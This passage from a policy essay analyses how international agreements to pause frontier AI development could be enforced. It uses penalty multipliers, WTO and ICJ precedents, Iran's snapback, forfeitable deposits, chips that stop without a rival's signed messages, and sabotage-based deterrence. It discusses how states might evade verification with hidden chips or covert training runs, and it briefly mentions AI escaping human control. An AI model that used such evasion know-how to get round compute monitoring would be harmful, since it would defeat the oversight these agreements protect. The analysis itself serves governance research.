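Those arbitrators punished a breach that had already ended. Canada had miscalculated some quotas in the first half of 2007 and corrected the method that July. In February 2009 the arbitrators gave it 30 days to make up for the excess shipments. If it did not, it was to collect an extra export charge on lumber from four provinces until it had raised about C$68 million. Canada offered a payment that the United States considered insufficient, and in April the United States put a 10 per cent duty on lumber from those provinces. Canada could not cancel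 the duty by pointing out that it now followed the rules. So governments can accept a remedy of this kind, at least for a fixed sum between two countries that trade a great deal.

The International Court of Justice has ordered much larger payments for much graver conduct. Ugandan troops fought in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1998 to 2003, and the Court ruled in 2005 that Uganda had violated the ban on the use of force. In February 2022 it awarded the Congo US$325 million, payable in five yearly instalments. The Congo had asked for more than US$11 billion. The Court thought the evidence was too weak to value most losses individually, so it awarded overall sums for injuries to people, damage to property and plundered resources.

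The Court's award against Uganda was about 3 per cent of the claim and came more than 18 years after the troops left. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, a dollar due after that delay was worth about 14 cents when they left. The prospect of such an award probably did nothing to deter the intervention. But Uganda paid the first instalment in September 2022, which shows that a state may pay for old conduct if the sum is modest and the state values its standing with the Court and its lenders.

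### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a breach brings a gain *G* at once. The other parties prove it with probability *p*, and the violator pays a penalty *P* after *L* years whether or not it has stopped. With a yearly discount factor *d*, the penalty deters if

*p* × *d*<sup>L</sup> × *P* ≥ *G*, which is the same as *P*/*G* ≥ 1/(*p* × *d*<sup>L</sup>)

If the chance of proof is 50%, the delay is five years and *d* is 0.9, the penalty must be 1/(0.5 × 0.59), or about 3.4 times the gain. A penalty equal to the gain would deter only a violator certain to pay it on the day of the breach. The table gives the multiplier for other cases.

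| Chance of proof | Penalty after 1 year, *d* = 0.9 | Penalty after 5 years, *d* = 0.9 | Penalty after 5 years, *d* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1.2 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| 50 per cent | 2.2 | 3.4 | 11.9 |
| 25 per cent | 4.4 | 6.8 | 23.8 |

If the violator also owed interest of about 11 per cent a year, delay would no longer reduce the penalty for a government with *d* at 0.9, and a penalty of twice the gain would be enough if the chance of proof were one-half. For an impatient government, with *d* at 0.7, the interest would have to be about 43 per cent. The leather panel refused any interest, so delay was profitable even for a company that had to return everything.

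The leather settlement's threefold sanction, which would follow a procedure of about four months, was large enough to deter a missed payment as long as the chance of enforcement was above roughly 35 per cent. Enforcement was close to certain, because Australia had to send the United States a receipt for each instalment.

The multiplier compensates for the chance that a violator escapes, so it should depend on how well the violator hid the breach. A state that openly turns inspectors away is almost sure to face a finding, so a penalty slightly above its gain would be enough. A secret training run needs the full multiplier. Brewster's version of retrospective retaliation has no multiplier, and it is based on the complainant's losses, which may be smaller than the violator's gain.

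### Successors, caution and the missing reason to stop

Critics of retrospective penalties object that the ministers who break a rule will often have left office by the time the penalty is due. The 0.7 column in the table already reflects this impatience and shows how large its effect is. Uganda was an exception, since President Yoweri Museveni had sent the troops in 1998 and was still in power in 2022. Interest and multipliers could in principle make the penalty big enough, but a minister who expects to leave office in two years gives little weight to a penalty due in five, whatever its size.

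Brewster also warns that governments might abandon new policies that were lawful but open to challenge, and thinks developing countries would suffer most because retaliation can hurt them more. A multiplier would make this worse, since a state wrongly found in breach would pay 3.4 times a gain it never had. Under the training limit of Scher and colleagues, such caution does little harm, because a state could stay well under 10<sup>24</sup> operations or ask inspectors to check its plans. Caution would do more harm under a ban on loosely defined kinds of research, so there the parties might reserve the multiplier for concealed breaches.

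Brewster also objects that a violator has less reason to stop once compliance no longer ends the sanction, and this objection is harder to answer. She expects retrospective damages to increase the incentive to drag out the case, which is certainly true of a lump sum. It is less true of a penalty that grows with the breach, because each extra month increases the penalty. An agreement could charge a state for every block of computation it used above the limit, and charge much less if the state stopped and reported itself.

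The charge would have to rise steeply towards the end of the run. Most of the gain probably comes when the model is finished, so a government that had paid for nine-tenths of a run would be tempted to pay for the rest.

### Violators who cannot be made to pay

A penalty affects a violator only up to the amount that others can collect. The economist Steven Shavell explained in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, that under private law a person or firm that may cause more harm than it can pay for will take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. Suppose a company worth US$10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of doing US$1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is US$1 billion, but the company's expected payment is only US$10 million, so it has one-hundredth of the incentive that full liability would give it.

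After a catastrophe, a state can owe more than it is able to pay, because no treasury could compensate the world for a pandemic or for an AI system that had escaped human control. The Court noted that Uganda could pay the award against it, so it did not decide how far to take a poor state's means into account.

A decisive lead has the same effect even when the violator is rich enough to pay. If the other parties could collect only a tenth of the penalty from a violator that had grown strong, the multiplier would rise from 3.4 to 34.

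After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a United Nations commission awarded US$52.4 billion to the victims and took the money from Iraqi oil exports, at first up to 30 per cent of the revenue. Iraq made the last payment in early 2022. The Security Council could make an unwilling Iraq pay because a military coalition had defeated Iraq and the Council controlled its oil sales. A state that had successfully broken out of an AI agreement would be stronger than the states trying to collect from it.

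One remedy, which Brewster mentions, is for states to post a bond in advance against later awards, though they would have to refill it after each one. Another country could collect a deposit it already held, even from a dominant state. But the deposit would deter a violation only if the expected gain were smaller than the deposit, and a government that expected a lasting advantage would accept losing it.

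### Charging for the risk in smaller cases

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around the judgment-proof problem for AI companies. He observes that courts can never make a company pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the courts, but they can make it pay when its system causes a smaller, compensable harm in a way that shows the system might have done something far worse. The court would add punitive damages for that larger risk, so that the company pays for it while it still can.

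Suppose a type of AI system has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a US$10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is US$100 million. If one such system in ten causes a smaller accident that a court can trace to the same danger, each of those accidents should carry an extra charge of US$1 billion. A developer deciding whether to release the system would then expect to pay an average of US$100 million, equal to the expected loss.

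Making a violator answer for the past might in one respect work better between states than in a domestic court. A private plaintiff must have been injured to sue, so a near miss that hurt nobody may never lead to a lawsuit. Under Article 3.8 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, adjudicators presume that a breach of the rules has harmed the complainant. An AI agreement with a similar presumption could make a state pay for a hidden cluster of chips or an unfinished training run before any damage occurred, while payment could still be enforced.

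Setting the size of the charge is a bigger problem. Suppose a hidden cluster has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a breakout that would cost the other parties US$5 trillion, and inspectors find one cluster in four. The expected loss is US$100 billion per cluster, so the charge for each one found would be US$400 billion, more than seven times what Iraq paid over three decades. If the chance of a breakout were 0.02 per cent, the charge would be US$4 billion. Experts disagree about such risks by at least a factor of 100, and no government would let a panel choose between those figures after the event. The parties would need to fix a schedule of charges in advance, as Bronckers and van den Broek proposed for trade, and they would probably set the charges far too low to reflect the real risk.

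States would also have to accept punishment as such. Mercurio notes that punishment generally doesn't appear in public international law, which provides for cessation and reparation. A treaty could create an exception, but if it didn't, general law would not provide for punishment.

Weil's method also assumes that the same carelessness produces many small accidents for each large one. That fits a company that deploys unreliable systems, but a government planning one secret breakout might commit only one smaller offence, or none, before it succeeded. Penalising small offences would therefore be more effective against states drifting towards a dangerous capability by hiding chips or delaying inspections than against a state that had already decided to break out.

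### The penalty in the month-12 breach

In the month-12 breach, a WTO-style case would end about five years after the violator began, too late for a conditional sanction. A penalty for past conduct would still apply, and if the chance of proving the breach were one in two, the penalty would need to be multiplied by 3.4.

In Gan's game, breaking out alone is worth 0.7 more than a pause that both sides keep, so the penalty would have to be roughly 2.4, almost everything the country gets from the pause. Nobody could count on the violator to accept that voluntarily. If refusing meant that both countries went back to racing, it would lose 1.5, so it would rather let the agreement collapse than accept a larger penalty. In month 73 it would lose even less by refusing, since the pause would have been over for three years.

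Collecting the penalty would therefore depend on force or trade sanctions against a state that had been ahead in AI for years. If its lead had faded, large trading partners could perhaps still collect. A retrospective penalty would then improve on the WTO's remedy, because the violator could not escape it by stalling and then withdrawing the offending measure.

Under the four-month procedure that the United States and Australia agreed on for their leather dispute, if the leader began in month 15, the arbitrators would rule by month 19, about 50 days before the violator caught up. If the violator stopped then, before it had made its gain, the penalty would need to offset only the chance that nobody had discovered the run. If discovery was as likely as not, that penalty would be a little over 0.7 on Gan's scale, about half of the 1.5 that the violator would accept to keep the pause alive. But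 a government 50 days from overtaking its rival might refuse to stop, and the award would then have only the force of the sanctions that other states were ready to impose that week.

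## Letting consequences begin without a ruling

Every remedy tested so far depends on a ruling that a state has broken a rule, and reaching that ruling takes up most of the available time. Negotiators could instead make the consequence start automatically, so that the accused state has to act to stop it. The trigger might be an accusation, a missing signal to a chip, or the other side's decision to resume its own development.

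### Snapback and the sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme, and the United Nations Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions in return. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted that July, included a procedure for restoring them, which diplomats called *snapback*.

Any state in the agreement could notify the Council that it believed Iran was in "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, they returned at the end of the thirtieth day. Because a permanent member can veto any resolution, the United States, Britain or France could each bring the sanctions back alone, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop them. The WTO's reverse consensus rule also prevents a single state from blocking a remedy, but only after years of proceedings, whereas snapback's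 30-day period began with the accusation and required no ruling from a judge.

France, Germany and Britain sent the notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed in the Council by nine votes to four, with two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

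This is fast enough for the month-12 breach, because sanctions would start in month 16, about four and a half months before the violator caught up. If the breach came in month 24 and was also discovered after three months, sanctions would start about 1.7 months before the violator caught up.

The 30 days were only a small part of the delay. Iran first exceeded the limits on its uranium in July 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement and restored its own sanctions. Iran announced what it was doing, so the Europeans did not have to detect anything. They waited six years because they hoped to save the agreement, and acted shortly before the snapback procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025. A government still has to choose to make the accusation. The leader of an AI race would have more reason to hurry than the Europeans, who were not racing Iran, but an ally of the violator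 would not.

Iran, Russia and China said that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by breaking their own promises, and that they had skipped the agreement's dispute procedure. In October the three governments told the United Nations that the resolution had expired and the sanctions were void. The United States had met a similar objection in August 2020, when it tried to use snapback two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disputed its right to do so, and the Council ignored the American claim that the sanctions were back. Because snapback required no ruling on the breach, the argument shifted to who was entitled to allege one. This mattered a great deal in 2025 because China, which called the sanctions void, buys most of Iran's exported oil.

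The threat did have some effect on Iran. Iran had suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June, but on 9 September, during the 30-day countdown, it agreed in Cairo on terms for their return. Once the sanctions were back, Iran said the agreement no longer applied, and formally ended it in November. Inspectors still could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. The case is a poor test of how much snapback sanctions hurt, because American sanctions were already causing most of the damage. It is better evidence that such a threat is most useful before anyone carries it out.

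An AI agreement would also need sanctions that could hurt within weeks. Cutting off sales of new chips would do little to a state that already had the chips for its forbidden run. The Security Council could restore earlier sanctions, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would have to write theirs in advance and put them into domestic law.

### Deposits that the violator forfeits

The bond Brewster mentioned, which states would have to refill after each award, does not require other governments to give up trade. But a state may stop refilling it, as Iran did with a similar account set up under the 1981 agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran. The account, at a Dutch bank, started with US$1 billion of Iran's frozen assets. A tribunal in The Hague used it to pay Americans who won claims against Iran, and Iran had to top it up whenever it fell below US$500 million. The account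 paid out more than US$2 billion, but Iran stopped refilling it in late 1992, and in December 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had breached its duty to do so. The original deposit did not depend on Iran's cooperation because the United States had already frozen the money, but each later payment did.

Refilling is less important for a breakout, since there may never be a second one. The size of the deposit matters more. Suppose that in Gan's game, where keeping the pause pays 2.5, breaking out 3.2 and racing 1.0, a violator discovered in time also forfeits a deposit *B*. Its expected payoff from cheating is then no better than complying if the chance *p* of timely discovery satisfies

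*p* ≥ 0.7/(2.2 + *B*)

Without a deposit, *p* must be 32 per cent. A deposit worth 1.0 lowers the required *p* to 22 per cent, which needs less monitoring and so allows a shorter response window. The minimum window falls from 6.89 months to about 4.4. By Gan's figures for the follower's catch-up time, the agreement could then last until about month 30 instead of month 18.9.

If the violator were certain to lose its deposit whenever the breach came to light, a deposit of 0.7 would be enough even if the breach were not discovered in time. That assumes the holder would dare to withhold the money from a state that had become dominant.

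In Gan's game, 1.0 is two-fifths of everything a country gets from the pause, and governments have never posted security on that scale. The closest precedent was involuntary. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about US$300 billion of its central bank's reserves, most of them held in Belgium. The freeze did not end the war, and the governments then argued for years over whether they could lawfully confiscate the money. Agreeing on forfeiture rules beforehand would have avoided that argument, but a government planning a breach would probably move its reserves home first, so the deposit must be something it cannot withdraw quietly.

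### Chips that stop unless the other side agrees

Computing hardware could serve as that kind of deposit. In one version of Aarne and Petrie's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the tamper-resistant processors described earlier would enforce a set of rules as well as keep records. The parties could change those rules only through cryptographically signed updates. The chips would not take part in a training run above the agreed limit, so nobody would have to make an accusation and a violator would have no delay to exploit.

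Finke describes a related design in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. He hopes for such a system, but his plan doesn't rely on it. Without it, he thinks the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

The most detailed version of the idea is Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends but does not predict. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July and its central proposal, a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. In the scenario, the two countries delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040.

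Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the plan's enforcement mechanism, called *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. If China detected a breach, it could stop sending them. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, under the same arrangement in reverse. In a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says the rivals could also destroy the data centres in these third countries if the deal failed.

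This would stop a forbidden run on declared chips within hours. Whether it would stop the month-12 breach depends largely on whether the follower has undeclared chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would leave 1.5 per cent untraced. Gan's follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow, and learns the rest from the leader. If the leader owned half the world's chips, the untraced ones would equal 3 per cent of its stock, so a government that collected most of them could run the breach in the example on hidden hardware.

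It would probably not collect them all, since smugglers and companies in many countries would own some. The untraced share would shrink each year as new chips were made, but Scher and colleagues are right that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A thousand hidden H100s running at half speed would pass the draft agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a little over three weeks, which is shorter than the snapback period.

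Against a hidden programme, withholding messages would only be a sanction. It would shut down the violator's ordinary AI services, which could be very painful, but the secret run would continue. The violator could also withhold its own messages, and the leader would then lose its data centres too.

Both sides would also have to trust the chips. American companies design most of the best ones, so China would want proof that they contained no hidden way to switch them off or exempt American users. Barnett warns that if people widely believed the monitoring could be defeated, this might undermine it as thoroughly as an actual defeat. His last resort is for states to power down or disconnect their chips and let rivals check. This would require very little trust, but states would lose the income from existing AI.

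The monitoring equipment is not ready, but Astral Codex Ten estimates that it is one to two years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where each could run computations without revealing its secrets. An agreement signed sooner would have to depend on people inspecting buildings.

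### Resuming development as the sanction

The leader's simplest response to a breach is to end its own pause, which requires no panel and no help from other governments. The general law of treaties also lets a party suspend or end a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. In the month-12 case, the leader would have about 2.6 months left after that notice period before its rival caught up.

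The threat deters only if the violator believes that the leader would carry it out. By the time the leader discovers the breach, the pause has already failed, and it must choose between restarting and waiting while its rival advances. Gan shows that restarting is the better choice if

(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)*χZ* > (*c* − *d*) + (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*Y*

Here *p*<sub>2</sub> is the probability of catastrophe if both countries advance and *p*<sub>1</sub> if only one does. *Z* is the value of strategic control and *χ* is the share of it that the country would win in a race. The left side is what the leader could recover by racing, discounted by the chance of catastrophe. The first term on the right, *c* − *d*, is the extra cost of development, and the last is the additional danger to *Y*, everything else the country values. With Gan's numbers the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2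 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the threat is credible.

The threat would stop being credible if racing were dangerous enough. With the other numbers unchanged, the two sides are equal when *p*<sub>2</sub> is about 53 per cent. Gan finds the same problem with the risks in his own scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and a completed 36-month pause only 2.3 per cent. The leader would then rather keep waiting than answer a breach, so no amount of monitoring could deter one. Safety research during the pause slowly makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat becomes credible. But the follower's catch-up time is shrinking too, and by month 10.4, before the month-12 breach, the agreement is no longer worth its monitoring costs.

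A lower risk does not help much either. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the leader would restart without hesitation, but the pause is then worth so little that the agreement holds for about three days at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. The threat to race is believable mainly when governments do not fear racing much, which also gives them less reason to sign.

Carrying out the threat also ends the benefit the agreement was meant to provide. Each country's payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.0, so the leader loses as much as the violator. The violator ends up exactly where it would have been without an agreement, and is therefore barely punished.

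The new race may be worse than the one the countries avoided. Computing power keeps growing during Gan's pause, so by month 15 the leader has 5.7 times as much as when it stopped, and research goes 2.4 times as fast. Forethought calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". If AI was almost certain to cause extinction, a faster race would change little. But if the risk was about 10 per cent, and a shortage of computing power would have kept AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, the collapse of a pause could cause the acceleration that governments had feared. The kill switches in Plan A partly address this, because a collapsed deal would leave neither side with the chips.

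A government can also take much longer to resume forbidden conduct than the law requires. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 treaty that banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States suspended its obligations four and a half years later, in February 2019, and left the treaty on 2 August. It tested a missile that the treaty had banned 16 days after leaving. Russia kept its missiles, and both countries were free to build more.

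### What the drafted agreements provide

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, considers evidence of a violation. This evidence would come from satellites and other intelligence, whistleblowers with a right to asylum, interviews with researchers, and auditors whom the two countries place in high-risk organisations. If the evidence is credible, the Council can order a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host state must open the site within 24 hours, and during that time officials may watch it and search anyone leaving. Each country would have to accept at most 20 such visits a year.

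Twenty-four hours is a good standard, but the Council must approve the inspection by consensus. While it has two members, the accused government can block an inspection of its own territory, much as a losing state could once block a ruling under the GATT. Scher and colleagues took the inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, so even a well-designed trigger may go unused. An AI agreement could still copy the convention's voting rule, and with two members on its Council, the accused could not stop a visit alone.

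The draft partly gets around the veto, because the United States and China would each run their own verification and receive everything the agreement's technical body learned. In practice, each would judge whether the other was complying. The main text describes enforcement in general terms. Countries would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then turn to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden development. The main text sets no dates for these steps, and a determined violator would benefit from a long first stage.

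In Plan A, too, each government decides for itself. Each side declares its chips and opens licensed sites to the other's auditors, and Kokotajlo does not want a single global regulator. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this only half of a deal, because the plan details how governments would see and could destroy each other's chips but has almost nothing on how they would make decisions together. That is a serious gap in an agreement meant to last a decade. If the only remedy is to destroy both countries' data centres, neither government will use it over an undeclared cluster of 500 chips.

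The third proposal needs no treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. They compared this to nuclear deterrence and thought it already described relations between the major powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

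| Proposal | Who decides that a breach occurred | Evidence | Time to the first consequence | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | The Executive Council, by consensus for inspections; the United States and China also judge separately | Intelligence, whistleblowers, interviews, auditors, inspections | Inspectors enter within 24 hours of the Council's decision | Diplomacy, sanctions, then other means of disruption |
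| Plan A | Each government | Declared chips, audits by the rival | Chips stop soon after the messages do | Withheld messages, then destruction of data centres |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Each government | Its own intelligence | Whenever the rival can act | Covert sabotage, then physical strikes |

Any of these could take effect within the 5.6 months left after the leader discovers the month-12 breach. The last two could do so within days if the leader were willing, which is why they are dangerous. A government that discovered a suspicious data centre would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed rival over evidence it could not show to anyone else.

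### False alarms and convenient accusations

Gan's model assumes that every finding of a breach is true and public, and he acknowledges that false findings would make an agreement harder to reach. To deter a breach in month 12, the monitoring in his example needs about a 4.4 per cent chance each month of discovering one. Suppose the same monitoring also raised a false alarm in 2 per cent of months. If any alarm automatically ended the agreement, two countries that both obeyed it would have about a 52 per cent chance of ending up in a race during a 36-month pause. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, false alarms could occur no more than about once in 700 months.

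Inspections can prevent some of these mistakes if the agreement leaves time for them. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear reactor under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, which would have broken a 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium programme. An American team visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels unsuitable for a reactor. An automatic sanction would have ended the agreement over a mistaken suspicion. But the visit came about nine months after the public accusation, and in the month-12 case the violator would have overtaken the leader within that time.

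False accusations can also be deliberate. Any party to the Iran agreement could start snapback by stating that it believed there had been a breach, and the American government that tried to in 2020 had openly set out to destroy the agreement. If the sanction is resumed development, a country that regretted its promise to pause could use an accusation as cover for restarting. Deposits create a similar temptation if the accuser receives the money, so a forfeited deposit should probably go to someone else.

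Kill switches could also cause escalation. A government that thought its rival was about to cut off its chips might cut off the rival's first, or seize the data centres on its neighbour's soil. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that making both sides vulnerable does not necessarily make them stable. He also complains that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land. Both have sovereign governments that could refuse to let buildings on their territory be destroyed, or charge heavily for permission, a problem that does not arise with nuclear weapons on submarines.

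The risk would be smaller if automatic consequences followed only from facts that both sides could observe, such as a closed gate, a missing declaration or a chip that has stopped reporting. These facts do not prove that a forbidden training run took place, but nobody can dispute them. A closed gate could bring moderate sanctions on the second day and heavier ones each week until it opened. An innocent state could end them in an afternoon by opening the gate. Governments would decide on stronger measures, such as forfeiting a whole deposit or resuming development, and would still have to do so quickly. Automatic consequences would do nothing about a hidden run at a site that nobody suspects.

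### Why strict terms may keep states out

In Gan's game neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, and he counts only the resources spent on it. But the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose 2020 article he cites, argue that arms control is rare because the transparency that proves a state is complying can also reveal its weaknesses to a rival. An inspector who can confirm that a military data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn what the centre is doing and how to attack it.

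Gan's arithmetic leaves out the security that countries lose through openness, but this loss is easy to add. If each country loses 0.5, only 1.0 remains for monitoring, and the minimum response window rises from 6.89 months to 10.3. The follower's catch-up time drops below 10.3 months just before month 6. If the loss is more than about 0.64, the agreement cannot begin. There is therefore a limit to how fast and intrusive verification can be, even if the equipment is free.

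*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that countries may be much more likely to accept rules they can reliably verify, but that intrusive inspections can put them off by raising worries about sovereignty. Barnett expects particular trouble over military sites and secret research programmes, because rivals would want to see inside even if there were nothing there. Finke adds that a state that feels too tightly bound may sign and then cheat, so he wants the agreement to allow withdrawal.

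A country's position in the race also affects how willing it is to accept an agreement's terms. If the leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race instead of 50, the follower gains less from pausing, and Gan's agreement can hold only until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. At 60 per cent, it can hold only until month 2.9. The follower is the country most tempted to cheat, so harsher penalties aimed at it would be the terms it is least willing to accept.

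Governments have sometimes accepted intrusive terms when they were frightened enough. Finke points out that non-nuclear states accepted unprecedented outside control, in the form of inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, because they took the danger of nuclear war seriously. He assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would already be similarly concerned. That seems reasonable for a few large powers, but more doubtful for the states that make chip-making equipment or would host someone else's data centres. Friedman expects those states to bargain over security guarantees, access to technology and exemptions.

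Negotiators could also make the agreement more valuable to keep. Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause would fall by about a third if both countries did the same amount of safety research during the pause and let each other verify it. In his game, this reduction shortens the minimum response window to 5.44 months and lets the agreement last until month 25.5. The gain would remain even if the cost of monitoring rose by 27 per cent. Neither country would have to accept a harsher penalty, but each would have to open its safety laboratories as well as its data centres.
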